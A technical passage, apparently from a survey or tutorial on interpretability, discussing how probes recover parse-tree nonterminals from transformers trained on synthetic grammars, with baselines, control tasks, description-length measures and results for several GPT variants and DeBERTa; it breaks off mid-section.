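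A bilinear probe poses a problem because it can do some of the parsing itself. In the inside recursion, each term is the product of a value for the left child, a value for the right child, and the probability of a rule. This is a bilinear form in which M holds the rule probabilities. (For the three-symbol rules in Parley's grammars, the corresponding step is trilinear.) Zhao and colleagues designed a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm, in which an attention head computes this form by taking the product of two positions' vectors, weighted by a matrix of rule probabilities. A bilinear probe could therefore perform the same computation as one such head, and output the parent even if the hidden states contain only the two children.

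Hewitt and Manning's structural probe computes the squared distance between two transformed vectors, which includes a product of the two. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) develops simpler versions of the nonlinear probes that others had built from the structural probe. For generated grammars, researchers usually go beyond a linear probe by adding a second layer.

### Two-layer readouts

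A two-layer probe computes a set of weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function such as max(0, z) to get its hidden units, and takes weighted sums of those. Zhao and colleagues tried a two-layer probe with 16 hidden units alongside their linear probes because the relation between the hidden states and the span probabilities might not be linear. For spans of ten words, the two-layer probe's predictions were much closer to the true values than the linear probe's. Either the network stores these probabilities in a nonlinear form, or the probe computes part of the answer itself.

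Garnier-Brun and colleagues used probes with 64 hidden units to read ancestor symbols from the 128-dimensional vectors of a masked-token model. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and level, and applied the same probe at every position. They trained each probe on 16,384 labelled strings of 16 symbols.

Their paper also shows what such a readout could compute. To find a parent from its two children, it needs products, and a two-layer network can build a product from squares:

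bc = ½[(b + c)² − b² − c²].

The first layer computes the squares, and the second adds them up, weighted by the rule probabilities. The first layer therefore needs units that square their input, which ordinary units can only approximate. Known children are easier to handle, because b and c are then each 0 or 1, and max(0, b + c − 1) equals bc exactly. Their grammar has four symbols, which make 16 possible pairs of children, so 16 of the readout's 64 hidden units would be enough to look up every parent.

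A two-layer probe may therefore make it seem that the network computed the parent symbol when the network only gathered the two children at one position and the probe combined them. The network must still do the gathering. As Garnier-Brun and colleagues note, a probe that reads a single position cannot identify an ancestor perfectly unless attention has already brought in information from the rest of that ancestor's constituent.

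They checked in two ways that the accuracy didn't come from the readouts alone. They compared layers using readouts of the same size trained on the same strings, so any difference in accuracy between layers had to come from the hidden states. They also trained readouts on only the first and last positions and tested them on all 16. Accuracy fell somewhat, because a readout can't fully separate position from symbol at positions it has never seen, but the levels still appeared in the same order across the layers.

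### Linear does not mean small

Allen-Zhu and Li gave the probe 16 heads and position vectors of size 1,024. They trained it for 30,000 steps on batches of 60 windows, or 1.8 million windows in total, using freshly generated strings. For pretraining, they had joined strings end to end, with markers in between, and cut the result into windows of 512 symbols. If the probe's windows were the same length, it trained on about 0.9 billion labelled symbols, almost a fifth of the 4.9 billion unlabelled symbols used to train the network (100,000 steps of 96 windows).

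The probe also has many parameters. In the formula, each head has its own vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 512 positions, or about 8.4 million parameters in total. If the code instead divides the 1,024 numbers among the heads, as attention layers usually do, the total is about half a million. The matrices F_r add only about 200,000, because the hard cfg3 grammars have 16 nonterminals.

| Probe | Hidden states read | Form | Adjustable numbers |
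| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parley | 1 | linear | 4,104 |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | 1 | two-layer | 8,516 |
| Zhao and colleagues, span probabilities | 2 | linear | 1,537 |
| Zhao and colleagues, span probabilities | 2 | two-layer | 24,609 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | up to 512 | linear | about 8.6 million |

The rows for Zhao and colleagues assume vectors of 768 numbers. The linear multi-head probe has about a thousand times as many parameters as Garnier-Brun and colleagues' nonlinear readout, and a tenth as many as the 86-million-parameter network it examines. A linear probe's output is a linear function of the hidden states, but the probe can read any number of them, have any number of parameters and train on any amount of labelled data.

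A linear probe with many inputs can learn regularities of the grammar from the labels, even though fresh strings in every batch prevent it from memorising. The toy grammar is an extreme case. A head that puts all its weight on position 2 can label position 1 perfectly, because a y at position 2 means that position 1 belongs to an A, and an x means a B. Even an untrained network's hidden states carry that symbol, so the probe would score perfectly at position 1 on a network that has learned nothing. The accuracy of a multi-head probe therefore needs a baseline from an untrained network, and control tasks can show how readily a probe learns arbitrary labels.

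The large amount of training data does make a low score more informative. If a probe still fails after 0.9 billion labelled symbols, the hidden states probably don't hold the information in a form that this kind of function can extract. Success is more informative when the probe has to learn to find the symbols from little data. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), a study of small networks that learn from successive snapshots of a larger one, used the same multi-head probe on Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars with only 51,200 training examples, about a thirty-fifth as many. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their accuracies weren't very sensitive to the number of heads or the size of the position vectors, but this doesn't show how much the amount of data matters. Plotting accuracy against the number of training strings would show this with little extra work.

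### Practical choices

In a next-token model, the natural place to probe for a nonterminal is the last position of its constituent, because that is the first point at which the model has seen the whole constituent. If the grammar sometimes requires lookahead, the following position is worth trying too. Parley could use fixed positions because all his test strings had the same tree shape. In cfg3, constituents end at different positions in different strings, so the program that generates the strings also has to record those positions. In a masked-token model, the probe can use any position in the constituent.

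The training task also affects what a position is likely to hold. Parley trained his models only on the last symbol of each string, so the state at position 9 is never used to make its own prediction and is useful only to later positions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models, every state is also used to predict the next symbol, and the information needed for that prediction shares the vector with any record of the parse.

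Parley standardised the hidden states before fitting. The usual method is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, with both computed on the probe's training set. This stops a few coordinates with large values from dominating the fit, and makes a penalty on large weights apply equally to all coordinates. A linear probe can still represent the same functions, because W and b can compensate for the shift and scaling.

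Such a penalty is the standard form of regularisation, and it matters most when there are few labelled strings. Parley regularised his probes by checking that they did about equally well on the training and test sets. Choosing the strength of the penalty on a third set of strings is safer, because the test score then doesn't affect the choice. Allen-Zhu and Li used only a light penalty (a weight decay of 0.001, compared with 0.1 in pretraining), which is reasonable when no string repeats.

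The last choice is whether to train one probe per level or a joint probe for all levels. For a linear probe on a single state, this makes almost no difference, because each nonterminal has its own row of W. If each level also has its own softmax, fitting the levels together is the same as fitting them separately. In a joint two-layer readout, however, the levels would share hidden units, and in a joint multi-head probe they share position weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used a joint probe, so the same 16 heads were used for level-6 constituents of two or three symbols and level-2 constituents of about a hundred. If a joint probe like this scores badly at one level, training a separate probe for that level will show whether the shared heads were the problem.

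## Baselines and controls

As a baseline on cfg3h, Allen-Zhu and Li fitted their usual multi-head probe to the hidden states of a copy of their relative-attention GPT with random weights. On fresh strings, the probe correctly predicted a position's level-2 ancestor 92.8% of the time. A probe's score on a trained network therefore means little unless we compare it with what the same probe, or something simpler, gets without one.

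### Random networks

Each hidden state of an untrained network is a fixed, arbitrary mixture of the symbols up to that position. A probe can learn from the labels which mixtures go with which nonterminal, so the random-network baseline measures how much of the parse a probe can recover without anything the network learns in training.

| Grammar | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
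| cfg3b | 85.0 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| cfg3h | 67.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 66.3 | 92.8 |
| cfg3f | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| cfg3e1 | 45.4 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 47.2 | 76.3 |

*Accuracy (%) on ancestor symbols, untrained network*

The first three grammars have three symbols at each of these levels, so random guessing would be 33% accurate. The baseline is well above that and tends to be lowest in the middle of the tree. At level 6, nearest the string, a few neighbouring symbols are often enough to identify the nonterminal. Near the root, much of the baseline's accuracy probably comes from position in the string.

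The untrained-network baseline varies so much between grammars that their raw scores aren't comparable. The original GPT-2 design, fully trained on cfg3f, scores 85.9% at level 2, which is lower than the untrained network's score on cfg3h. The easy grammar cfg3e1 leaves the most room for a trained network to improve on the baseline. It has 81 symbols at level 5, and probing the untrained network identifies the correct one only 27.6% of the time.

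Allen-Zhu and Li compared all their models with the same untrained network, including models with a different attention design and a masked-token model that reads in both directions. An untrained copy of each architecture would be a closer match, since architectures differ in how they mix symbols before any training.

### Position alone

The root of cfg3f has four equally likely rules:

```
root → 20 21 | 20 19 21 | 21 19 19 | 20 20
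```

Three of the root symbol's four expansions start with 20, so always guessing 20 as the first level-2 constituent is right 75% of the time. String length also helps with guessing, because strings with three level-2 constituents are about one and a half times as long as strings with two.

Suppose a classifier knows where the level-2 constituents begin and end but nothing about the symbols inside them. If there are two, the first must be a 20 and the second is a 20 or a 21 with equal probability. If there are three, the middle one must be a 19, and the classifier has an even chance on each of the others. By a rough calculation, it would be right at about 70% of all positions. The untrained network's 68.6% is slightly below this, so position and length could account for nearly all of that accuracy. The root of cfg3h has only two or three rules, which may be why the grammar's level-2 baseline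 is so high.

The multi-head probe doesn't even need the network to tell it the position. Its weights differ from position to position, and hidden states usually have some average value in common, so the probe can produce a different default answer at each position. (This assumes that strings start at a fixed place in the probe's input.)

A position-only baseline is easy to build by counting how often each label occurs at each position in strings of each length, using a large sample, and always predicting the most common one. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how often each symbol occurs at each position to check that their models' generated strings matched the grammar, but they didn't report how well a classifier based on those frequencies would score.

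### Rare labels

Boundaries raise a different problem, because near the root they are so rare that always predicting "no boundary" is about 99% accurate. On average, 2.5 of the roughly 250 positions in a cfg3f string are level-2 boundaries. One of these is always the end of the string, which an end marker identifies. A classifier that predicts a boundary only there makes an average of 1.5 mistakes per string and is about 99.4% accurate.

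Allen-Zhu and Li don't give these figures, but they follow from the grammar's rules, and the same calculation works at every level:

| Level | "Yes" only at the string's end (calculated) | Untrained network (measured) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 61.1 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

*Accuracy (%) on boundaries in cfg3f*

From level 5 to level 2, the two columns agree to within 0.1 points. At these levels, the probe on the untrained network has probably learned to recognise only the end of the string. It finds boundaries inside the string only at level 6.

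The trained models score 99.7 to 99.8% at level 2, which amounts to between a half and three-quarters of a mistake per string on average. Each string has only 1.5 internal boundaries on average, so if every mistake were a missed boundary, the probe would miss between a third and a half of the boundaries. Accuracy alone can't rule this out. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the boundary labels are heavily skewed, and they scaled the colours of their charts separately for each level to allow for it.

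A better measure is recall, the share of true boundaries that the probe finds. The classifier that predicts a boundary only at the end of the string has a recall of 40%, or zero if the end doesn't count. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on boundaries and its accuracy on other positions, is then 50%, the same as random guessing. Another option is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen boundary higher than a randomly chosen non-boundary. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) used it for labels that were positive only 17% or 28% of the time, depending on the model.

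When only 1% of positions are boundaries, even these measures can overstate a probe's performance. A false-alarm rate of 1% hardly affects balanced accuracy, but in a cfg3f string it produces about 2.5 false level-2 boundaries, as many as there are true ones. Precision, the share of predicted boundaries that are real, is therefore worth reporting as well.

### Control tasks

None of these baselines measures how easily the probe could have learned some other labelling of the same hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing this directly with a *control task*. They gave every English word a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these tags from ELMo's hidden states. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and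 Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large two-layer probe learns random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes the real tags. Hewitt and Liang suggested considering selectivity when choosing a probe's size and regularisation. Shrinking the hidden layer worked well, but dropout, the most popular form of regularisation, did not reliably help.

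Selectivity can also differ substantially between a trained and an untrained network when accuracy barely does. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

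Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task. If so, the same kind of probe should learn the random labels equally well from any representation. But subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 75.7% on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The hidden states clearly matter too, which suggests a problem with the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after its own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task. That score made the method look the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the standard check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

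### Random labels for a grammar

Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't carry over directly to cfg3, which has only three terminals. If each terminal were given a random label, any probe could predict the labels from the current symbol, so control accuracy would be close to 100% and selectivity would be zero or negative.

Giving each position its own random label makes the control task too hard. All the positions in a constituent share an ancestor, which helps the multi-head probe when it averages over neighbouring positions. Labels that changed at random within a constituent would be much harder to learn, so the control would overstate the probe's selectivity.

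A suitable control has to keep the constituents and randomise only their names. One way is to shuffle the right-hand sides of the rules among the nonterminals. In the toy grammar, A produces xy or yyx, and B produces yx or xxy. In the control, C produces xy or yx, and D produces yyx or xxy. The string yyxyx has the real labels A A A B B and the control labels D D D C C. The boundaries stay the same and every constituent still has a single label, but the grouping is arbitrary.

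This works as a control because the grammar is context-free. Once a constituent has ended, only its symbol affects what can follow. Treating xy and yyx alike can therefore help a model predict the next token, since both are As, but grouping xy with yx would not. If the probe learns the real grouping much better than the shuffled ones, the hidden states probably reflect the grammar's categories.

Some shuffles happen to be easy for a probe. For example, grouping xy with xxy, and yyx with yx, would let it identify each constituent from its last symbol. Averaging over several shuffles reduces this risk. The toy grammar allows only two groupings other than the real one, but the ten right-hand sides at level 6 of cfg3f can be divided among its three symbols in 4,200 ways.

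Selectivity should also be more informative at levels nearer the root. At level 6, each right-hand side is two or three terminals long. The model uses the most recent symbols to predict the next token, so a probe may learn any grouping of them. Further up the tree, the details of how a constituent was built are less useful for prediction, so the model is less likely to keep them.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used a different shuffle to control for position. They trained a probe on hidden states from language models' written-out reasoning to predict whether inserting a given state into a run where the model answers directly would make the answer correct. Insertion worked more often with states from early in the reasoning, so the probe might have been detecting only position. To test this, they trained a control probe on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. For one model,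 the control probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.552, compared with 0.836 for the real probe.

One control for a grammar probe is to swap complete sets of labels between strings of the same length, so that each string gets a plausible parse that belongs to another string. This preserves the constituents and how often each label occurs at each position, but removes the connection between the labels and the string's symbols. Any score above chance then comes from position and length.

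### Does the probe learn the task?

Control tasks assume that reading a label from the hidden states is different from learning to compute it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected that distinction. In their view, probing means estimating the mutual information between the label T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

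where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average log loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so each probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best bound. Researchers should then use the strongest probe they can train. Preferring selective probes, Pimentel and colleagues argue, penalises memorisation for no good reason, and the best solution to a control task is just a lookup table.

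Alain and Bengio stressed that no layer can add information about the input. Pimentel and colleagues argued that the hidden states almost certainly don't lose any either, because distinct sentences produce distinct hidden states. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the network.

In the toy grammar, 40% of positions belong to an A and 60% to a B, so the level-2 label of a random position has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The whole string determines the label, so the hidden states of any network that preserves the string, trained or not, together contain all 0.97 bits. The inside-outside algorithm can compute such figures exactly for other grammars, so there is no need to estimate them with a probe.

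Probing is still useful, even though the argument about information is right. Later layers of a transformer can use a symbol more easily if a weighted sum extracts it from the hidden state than if they have to parse the string again. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make syntax easier to extract, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction more carefully. Their experiments showed the need for a better definition. In principle, BERT's hidden states contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the word's identity does. Yet in six of eleven languages, their probes estimated slightly less information from BERT than from fastText, a simple set of word vectors. With a limited amount of data, the probes couldn't extract all the information in BERT's hidden states.

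### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of the effort needed to extract labels from hidden states. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send so that Bob can reconstruct the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, a short message is enough.

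The easier of their two methods is the online code. Alice sends the first small block of labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and block ends t₁, t₂, …, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_s log₂ p_s(labels t_s + 1 to t_{s+1} | hidden states),

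where p_s is the probe trained on the first t_s labels. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. A probe that reaches the same final accuracy only after seeing most of the data gives a long one.

Voita and Titov applied description length to the control task for parts of speech. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, their two-layer probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags had a shorter code (173 kilobits, against 302 for the random tags). Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while description length ranked them correctly every time.

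They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. The task closest to reading nonterminals was labelling the constituents of English sentences:

| Representation | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors only | 75.9 | 1,149 |
| Random first layer | 77.6 | 1,081 |
| Trained first layer | 86.4 | 570 |

Training the network raised the probe's accuracy by 8.8 points but cut the length of the code almost in half.

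Description length suits artificial grammars, where labelled data are easy to generate and a probe's final accuracy doesn't show whether it learned a pattern from the first thousand strings or needed millions. Baselines are still necessary, because a figure such as 570 kilobits is meaningless by itself and depends on the probe's design and training.

The calculation adds up the bits for each label separately, even though all the labels within a constituent are the same. The level-2 symbols of a cfg3f string depend only on which of the four root rules produced it, a choice that takes 2 bits to encode. Sending one of three labels at each of 250 positions without compression would take about 396 bits. It makes more sense to code one label per constituent, at its last position.

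### Raw symbols and the exact ceiling

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed measuring what a representation adds beyond a simpler baseline. They compared BERT with word identity alone. In an artificial grammar, the natural baseline is the raw symbols in a window around the probed position.

In the toy grammar, the best guess from the current symbol alone is right 60% of the time, no better than always answering B. Adding the symbols on either side, or the string boundary where there is no neighbor, raises accuracy to 74%, and using the whole string raises it to 100%. A probe that scored 74% on a trained network would therefore not be evidence that the network used information from more than one symbol away.

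For cfg3, researchers can replace each hidden state with a three-dimensional one-hot vector for the terminal at that position and train the same probe on these vectors. Gradually adding neighboring terminals to the input shows how much local context the probe needs to match its score on the trained network's hidden states. A linear probe can't detect combinations of raw symbols, so a two-layer probe is worth training too. If a small nonlinear probe does as well on ten raw symbols as a linear probe does on the hidden states, the network may only have combined nearby symbols.

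The maximum accuracy of a probe can be computed exactly. For a probe that reads every position, it follows from the inside-outside probabilities and is 100% if the grammar is unambiguous. A probe that reads only one hidden state of a next-token model has a lower maximum because that state depends only on the prefix.

To find this lower ceiling, we need the probability of every way the string could continue. Let π(N, k, i) be the probability that the symbols produced by N *begin* with those at positions k to i, whatever comes after. With two-symbol rules,

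π(N, k, i) = Σ Pr[N → P Q] · ( π(P, k, i) + Σ_m α(P, k, m) · π(Q, m+1, i) ),

where α is the inside probability and m runs from k to i − 1. The first term covers the case where P accounts for all the symbols so far. In the second, P ends at position m and Q continues from there. (Rules with three symbols need another cut, as before.)

For a toy string that starts with x, the calculation gives A and B equal probability, hence the 50% limit at position 1.

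For a tridiagonal probe, the prefix is one symbol longer. If the test includes only positions where a constituent ends, the calculation should also condition on a constituent ending there. The calculation is practical for cfg3. Allen-Zhu and Li computed the grammar's true next-symbol probabilities for 20,000 strings, which requires a similar sum over continuations.

With both ends of the scale known, a score can be expressed as

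(probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

On level-2 boundaries in cfg3f, an accuracy of 99.7% is only halfway from the 99.4% baseline to the 100% ceiling.

### Repeated runs and comparisons between models

Allen-Zhu and Li report the random-network baseline throughout, but no control task, position-only score or raw-symbol probe. They also trained each model only once and gave no confidence intervals, explaining that they preferred to use their compute on other grammars and settings. The broad pattern recurs across seven grammars and several architectures, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But one run per model is not enough to tell whether a model that scores 99.8% is better than one that scores 99.7%.

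The probe's random seed can also affect the results. Voita and Titov found that which of ELMo's two upper layers was more accurate depended on the seed. The first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31% with one seed, but they scored 97.38% and 97.48% with another.

Error bars should be calculated with whole strings as the unit. A thousand cfg3f strings have 250,000 positions but only about 2,500 level-2 constituents, and a probe will often get an entire constituent right or wrong. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.06 points if the positions are treated as independent and 0.6 points if the constituents are. Even 0.6 may be too small, because constituents in the same string depend on each other. Mehrafarin and Konstas dealt with the same problem by keeping all the states from one question together when they split their data into training and test sets.

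Comparing probe scores between models requires another control, because one network's hidden states may be easier to read for reasons unrelated to syntax. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models and included a control probe for a non-syntactic property, the distance between two words' entries in a standard set of word vectors. The control probe's score still correlated strongly with the models' performance on one grammatical test. For a synthetic grammar, a comparable control would be a probe for the terminal twenty positions back. If one architecture beats another on this control as well as on nonterminals, its advantage may have little to do with parsing.

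### A minimum set of controls

The following would be enough to make a probe score on an artificial grammar interpretable. The first three don't need a network.

1. Report the score of a classifier that knows only the position and the string's length.
2. Fit linear and two-layer probes to the raw symbols, with windows of several widths.
3. Calculate the best possible accuracy from the symbols that the probed hidden states depend on.
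4. Fit the same probe to several untrained copies of the same architecture, with the same amount of labelled data.
5. Repeat the fit with shuffled right-hand sides, using at least five shuffles per level.
6. For boundaries, leave out the end of the string and report recall and precision for each level.
7. Plot accuracy against the number of labelled strings, or report the online code length, for trained and untrained networks.
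8. Train at least three networks from different random seeds, and compute the error bars by resampling whole strings.

If there isn't time to run every control, the shuffled rules matter most for a probe as large as Allen-Zhu and Li's, because its millions of parameters and vast supply of labels make it the most able to learn an arbitrary grouping. For a small linear probe on a single hidden state, the raw-symbol comparison is probably more useful.

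## What probes recover from trained models

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a separate model on about 4.9 billion symbols from each cfg3 grammar, then fitted the multi-head probe to the model's final layer. They did this for five versions of GPT. The standard version marks every symbol with its absolute position. The relative and rotary versions use the distance between symbols when computing attention. The other two are deliberately weak. In the position-only version, attention depends on distance but not on the symbols. In the uniform version, attention is fixed before training, and the eight heads in each layer average over the last 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on up to 255 positions, respectively. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained DeBERTa, a masked-token model with relative attention.

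These are the results for cfg3f, the hardest grammar:

| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GPT | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 | 0.00455 |
| Relative GPT | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 0.00043 |
| Rotary GPT | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 0.00060 |
| Position-only GPT | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 0.00093 |
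| Uniform GPT | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 0.00112 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 | not reported |

*Accuracy (%) on ancestor symbols, and divergence of the model's next-symbol probabilities from the true ones*

### Ancestor symbols

In the rotary model, the probe correctly predicts the level-2 ancestor for 94.2% of positions, even though a level-2 constituent is about 100 symbols long. A probe on an untrained network reaches 68.6%, so training closes about 82% of the gap between that baseline and 100%. In the standard GPT, training closes only 55% of the gap. At level 5 it closes 95% in both models, so the standard GPT's weakness is mostly in the symbols nearest the root.

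Probes are nearly perfect on the easier grammars. For all five GPT models, they score 100% at every level of cfg3b, at least 99.2% on cfg3i and at least 97.8% on cfg3h. The cfg3e1 result may be the most convincing. The probe picks the right one of 81 level-5 symbols essentially every time from the trained network, compared with 27.6% of the time from the untrained network. Position and string length can't explain a gap that large.

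Some of the errors on cfg3f could come from strings with more than one parse. DeBERTa reaches 99.6% at level 5, so ambiguity can account for at most about 0.4 points of error there, and the GPT models' other two points must have another cause. At levels 3 and 2, the best scores are 93.5% and 94.2%, so ambiguity could account for more of the errors.

Allen-Zhu and Li used fresh strings throughout pretraining, but they reached similar conclusions with a fixed set of 100 million symbols. The probe's success therefore doesn't depend on an unlimited supply of training strings.

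### Boundaries

Boundary accuracy is even higher, but the figures are easy to misread. The mistakes column below is the error rate multiplied by an average string length of 250. The number of internal boundaries follows from the grammar's rules.

| Level | Accuracy (%) | Boundaries inside the string | Mistakes per string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100 | 97 | about 0 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 36 | 3.0 |
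| 4 | 99.1 | 13 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

*Rotary GPT on cfg3f*

From level 5 to level 2, accuracy rises, but so does the number of mistakes per boundary, from one for every 12 internal boundaries to one for every three. The evidence for boundaries is therefore very strong near the string and much weaker near the root.

The standard GPT is almost as accurate as the rotary model on boundaries, scoring 98.3%, 98.8%, 99.3% and 99.7% at levels 5 to 2. At level 2 it makes about 0.8 mistakes per string, one and a half times as many as the rotary model. On the level-2 ancestor symbols, it makes 2.4 times as many mistakes as the rotary model.

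### The end of a constituent

Allen-Zhu and Li used their diagonal and tridiagonal probes to find out where the network stores each symbol. For the GPT models, these restricted probes still accurately predict both a constituent's symbol at its last position and whether a position is a boundary. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a constituent's symbol and the fact that it has ended are both available at or right next to its last position. In the toy string yyxyx, a probe would find A in the hidden state at position 3 and B in the state at position 5.

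Because boundaries are nested, some hidden states must encode several symbols at once. The last position of a cfg3f string ends a constituent at every level, and its ancestors at levels 2 to 6 could in principle form 3^5 = 243 combinations. A vector of 768 numbers can easily encode that many. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* leaves open how ordinary training leads models to encode grammatical structure in such dense vectors.

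The need for lookahead also shows up in Allen-Zhu and Li's attention measurements. The attending position is less sharply tied to a boundary than the position it attends to. They suggest that a model may have to read a few more symbols before it can tell that a constituent has ended.

These experiments show that the symbol is present at the end of the constituent, but it could also be elsewhere, since Allen-Zhu and Li tested locally for ancestor symbols only at constituent ends. A follow-up could fit the diagonal probe 1, 5 or 20 positions after each boundary. If accuracy dropped quickly, that would mean the model stores the symbol at the last position, whereas if it stayed high, the model would be carrying the symbol along as it reads.

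### Uneven trees

In cfg3, every terminal is at the same depth and constituents at a given level are broadly similar in size, so a network could guess from this regularity where constituents end. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore repeated the full-probe and constituent-end experiments on the cfg9 family, whose one-symbol rules can make a constituent near the root much shorter than usual.

The results were similar. The full probe recovered the ancestor symbols, and the local probes found them almost exactly at the ends of constituents. This extends the finding to uneven trees, and Allen-Zhu and Li take it as a sign that their method applies more broadly. However, cfg9 is still a layered family without recursion.

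### Probe scores and model quality

Ranking the uniform and relative models by their probe scores on cfg3f would put the worse predictor first. Both models score 93.5% at level 2, and the uniform model's scores at the other levels are equal or higher. But its divergence from the true next-symbol probabilities is 2.6 times as large as the relative model's (0.00112, compared with 0.00043).

Among the four GPT models other than the standard one, those with larger divergence have higher probe scores at levels 5 and 4, without exception. The pattern is almost the same on cfg3h, where the standard GPT's divergence is more than three times the relative model's, but its probe scores are higher at both levels. Each model comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise, though the repeated ordering makes that less likely.

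The uniform model may score higher than the relative model because its hidden states have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, which gives the probe a third more values to use. But the position-only model, a variant of the relative model without the extra width, also scores higher than the relative model at every level from 5 to 2. Its divergence is about twice the relative model's.

Another possibility is that the multi-head probe suits the position-only and uniform models unusually well. The probe combines hidden states with weights that depend only on position. Attention in these models works in much the same way, so to pass a symbol from one position to another, they have to store it in a form that can still be recovered after averaging with fixed weights. A network whose attention depends on content can store symbols in other ways, some of which may be harder for the probe to recover. Nobody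 has tested this, but one could compare the models again using a probe that reads only the ends of constituents.

Probe accuracy depends only on whether the correct label scores highest, whereas divergence depends on the exact probabilities of all possible next symbols. A model could therefore identify every constituent correctly and still be slightly wrong about how often each rule applies. The differences in divergence are also small in absolute terms. Over a string of 250 symbols, total divergence is about 0.28 for the uniform model and 0.11 for the relative one, compared with 1.1 for the standard GPT.

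Similar divergences can come with different probe scores, even when the divergences are large. The standard GPT has almost the same divergence on cfg3g and cfg3f (0.00450 and 0.00455), but its level-2 accuracy is 97.3% on the former and 85.9% on the latter. A very low probe score on a grammar is a good reason to suspect that the model has learned that grammar badly, but divergence is a better measure for ranking how well models have learned the language when they all do reasonably well. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem in English, where syntactic probe scores did not explain how well language models performed on targeted tests of grammar.

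Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention "surprisingly effective" in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. But they say that the uniform and position-only models do much worse than ordinary ones when trained on real text. Good probe scores on cfg3 are therefore weak evidence of how well an architecture would handle English.

### Masked-token models

On cfg3f, DeBERTa beats every GPT model at levels 5 and 4 but falls behind all of them at levels 3 and 2. Its level-2 accuracy of 77.5% is only 8.9 points above the untrained network's, and not far above the roughly 70% that a classifier could get from the positions of the level-2 constituents alone. The local probes at constituent ends don't recover the symbols near the root either.

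DeBERTa's advantage over GPT at the lower levels probably comes from its architecture. A level-5 constituent in cfg3f has about seven symbols on average, and DeBERTa's hidden states at all seven positions can depend on the whole constituent. In a GPT model, the hidden states at early positions depend on only part of it, so the probe has to get the missing information from later positions, using fixed weights.

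Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that probes fail near the root because a masked-token model doesn't need the nonterminals there. It can predict a missing token by matching patterns in the 20 or so tokens around it, without parsing the whole string.

The root rules of cfg3f help explain why next-token prediction differs from masked-token prediction. If the first level-2 constituent is a 21, the next must be a 19. At the start of the second constituent, a GPT model has not yet received any of that constituent's symbols, so identifying the first as a 21 helps it predict them. A masked-token model also receives the symbols after the gap, which are often enough to fill it.

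This is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results equally well:

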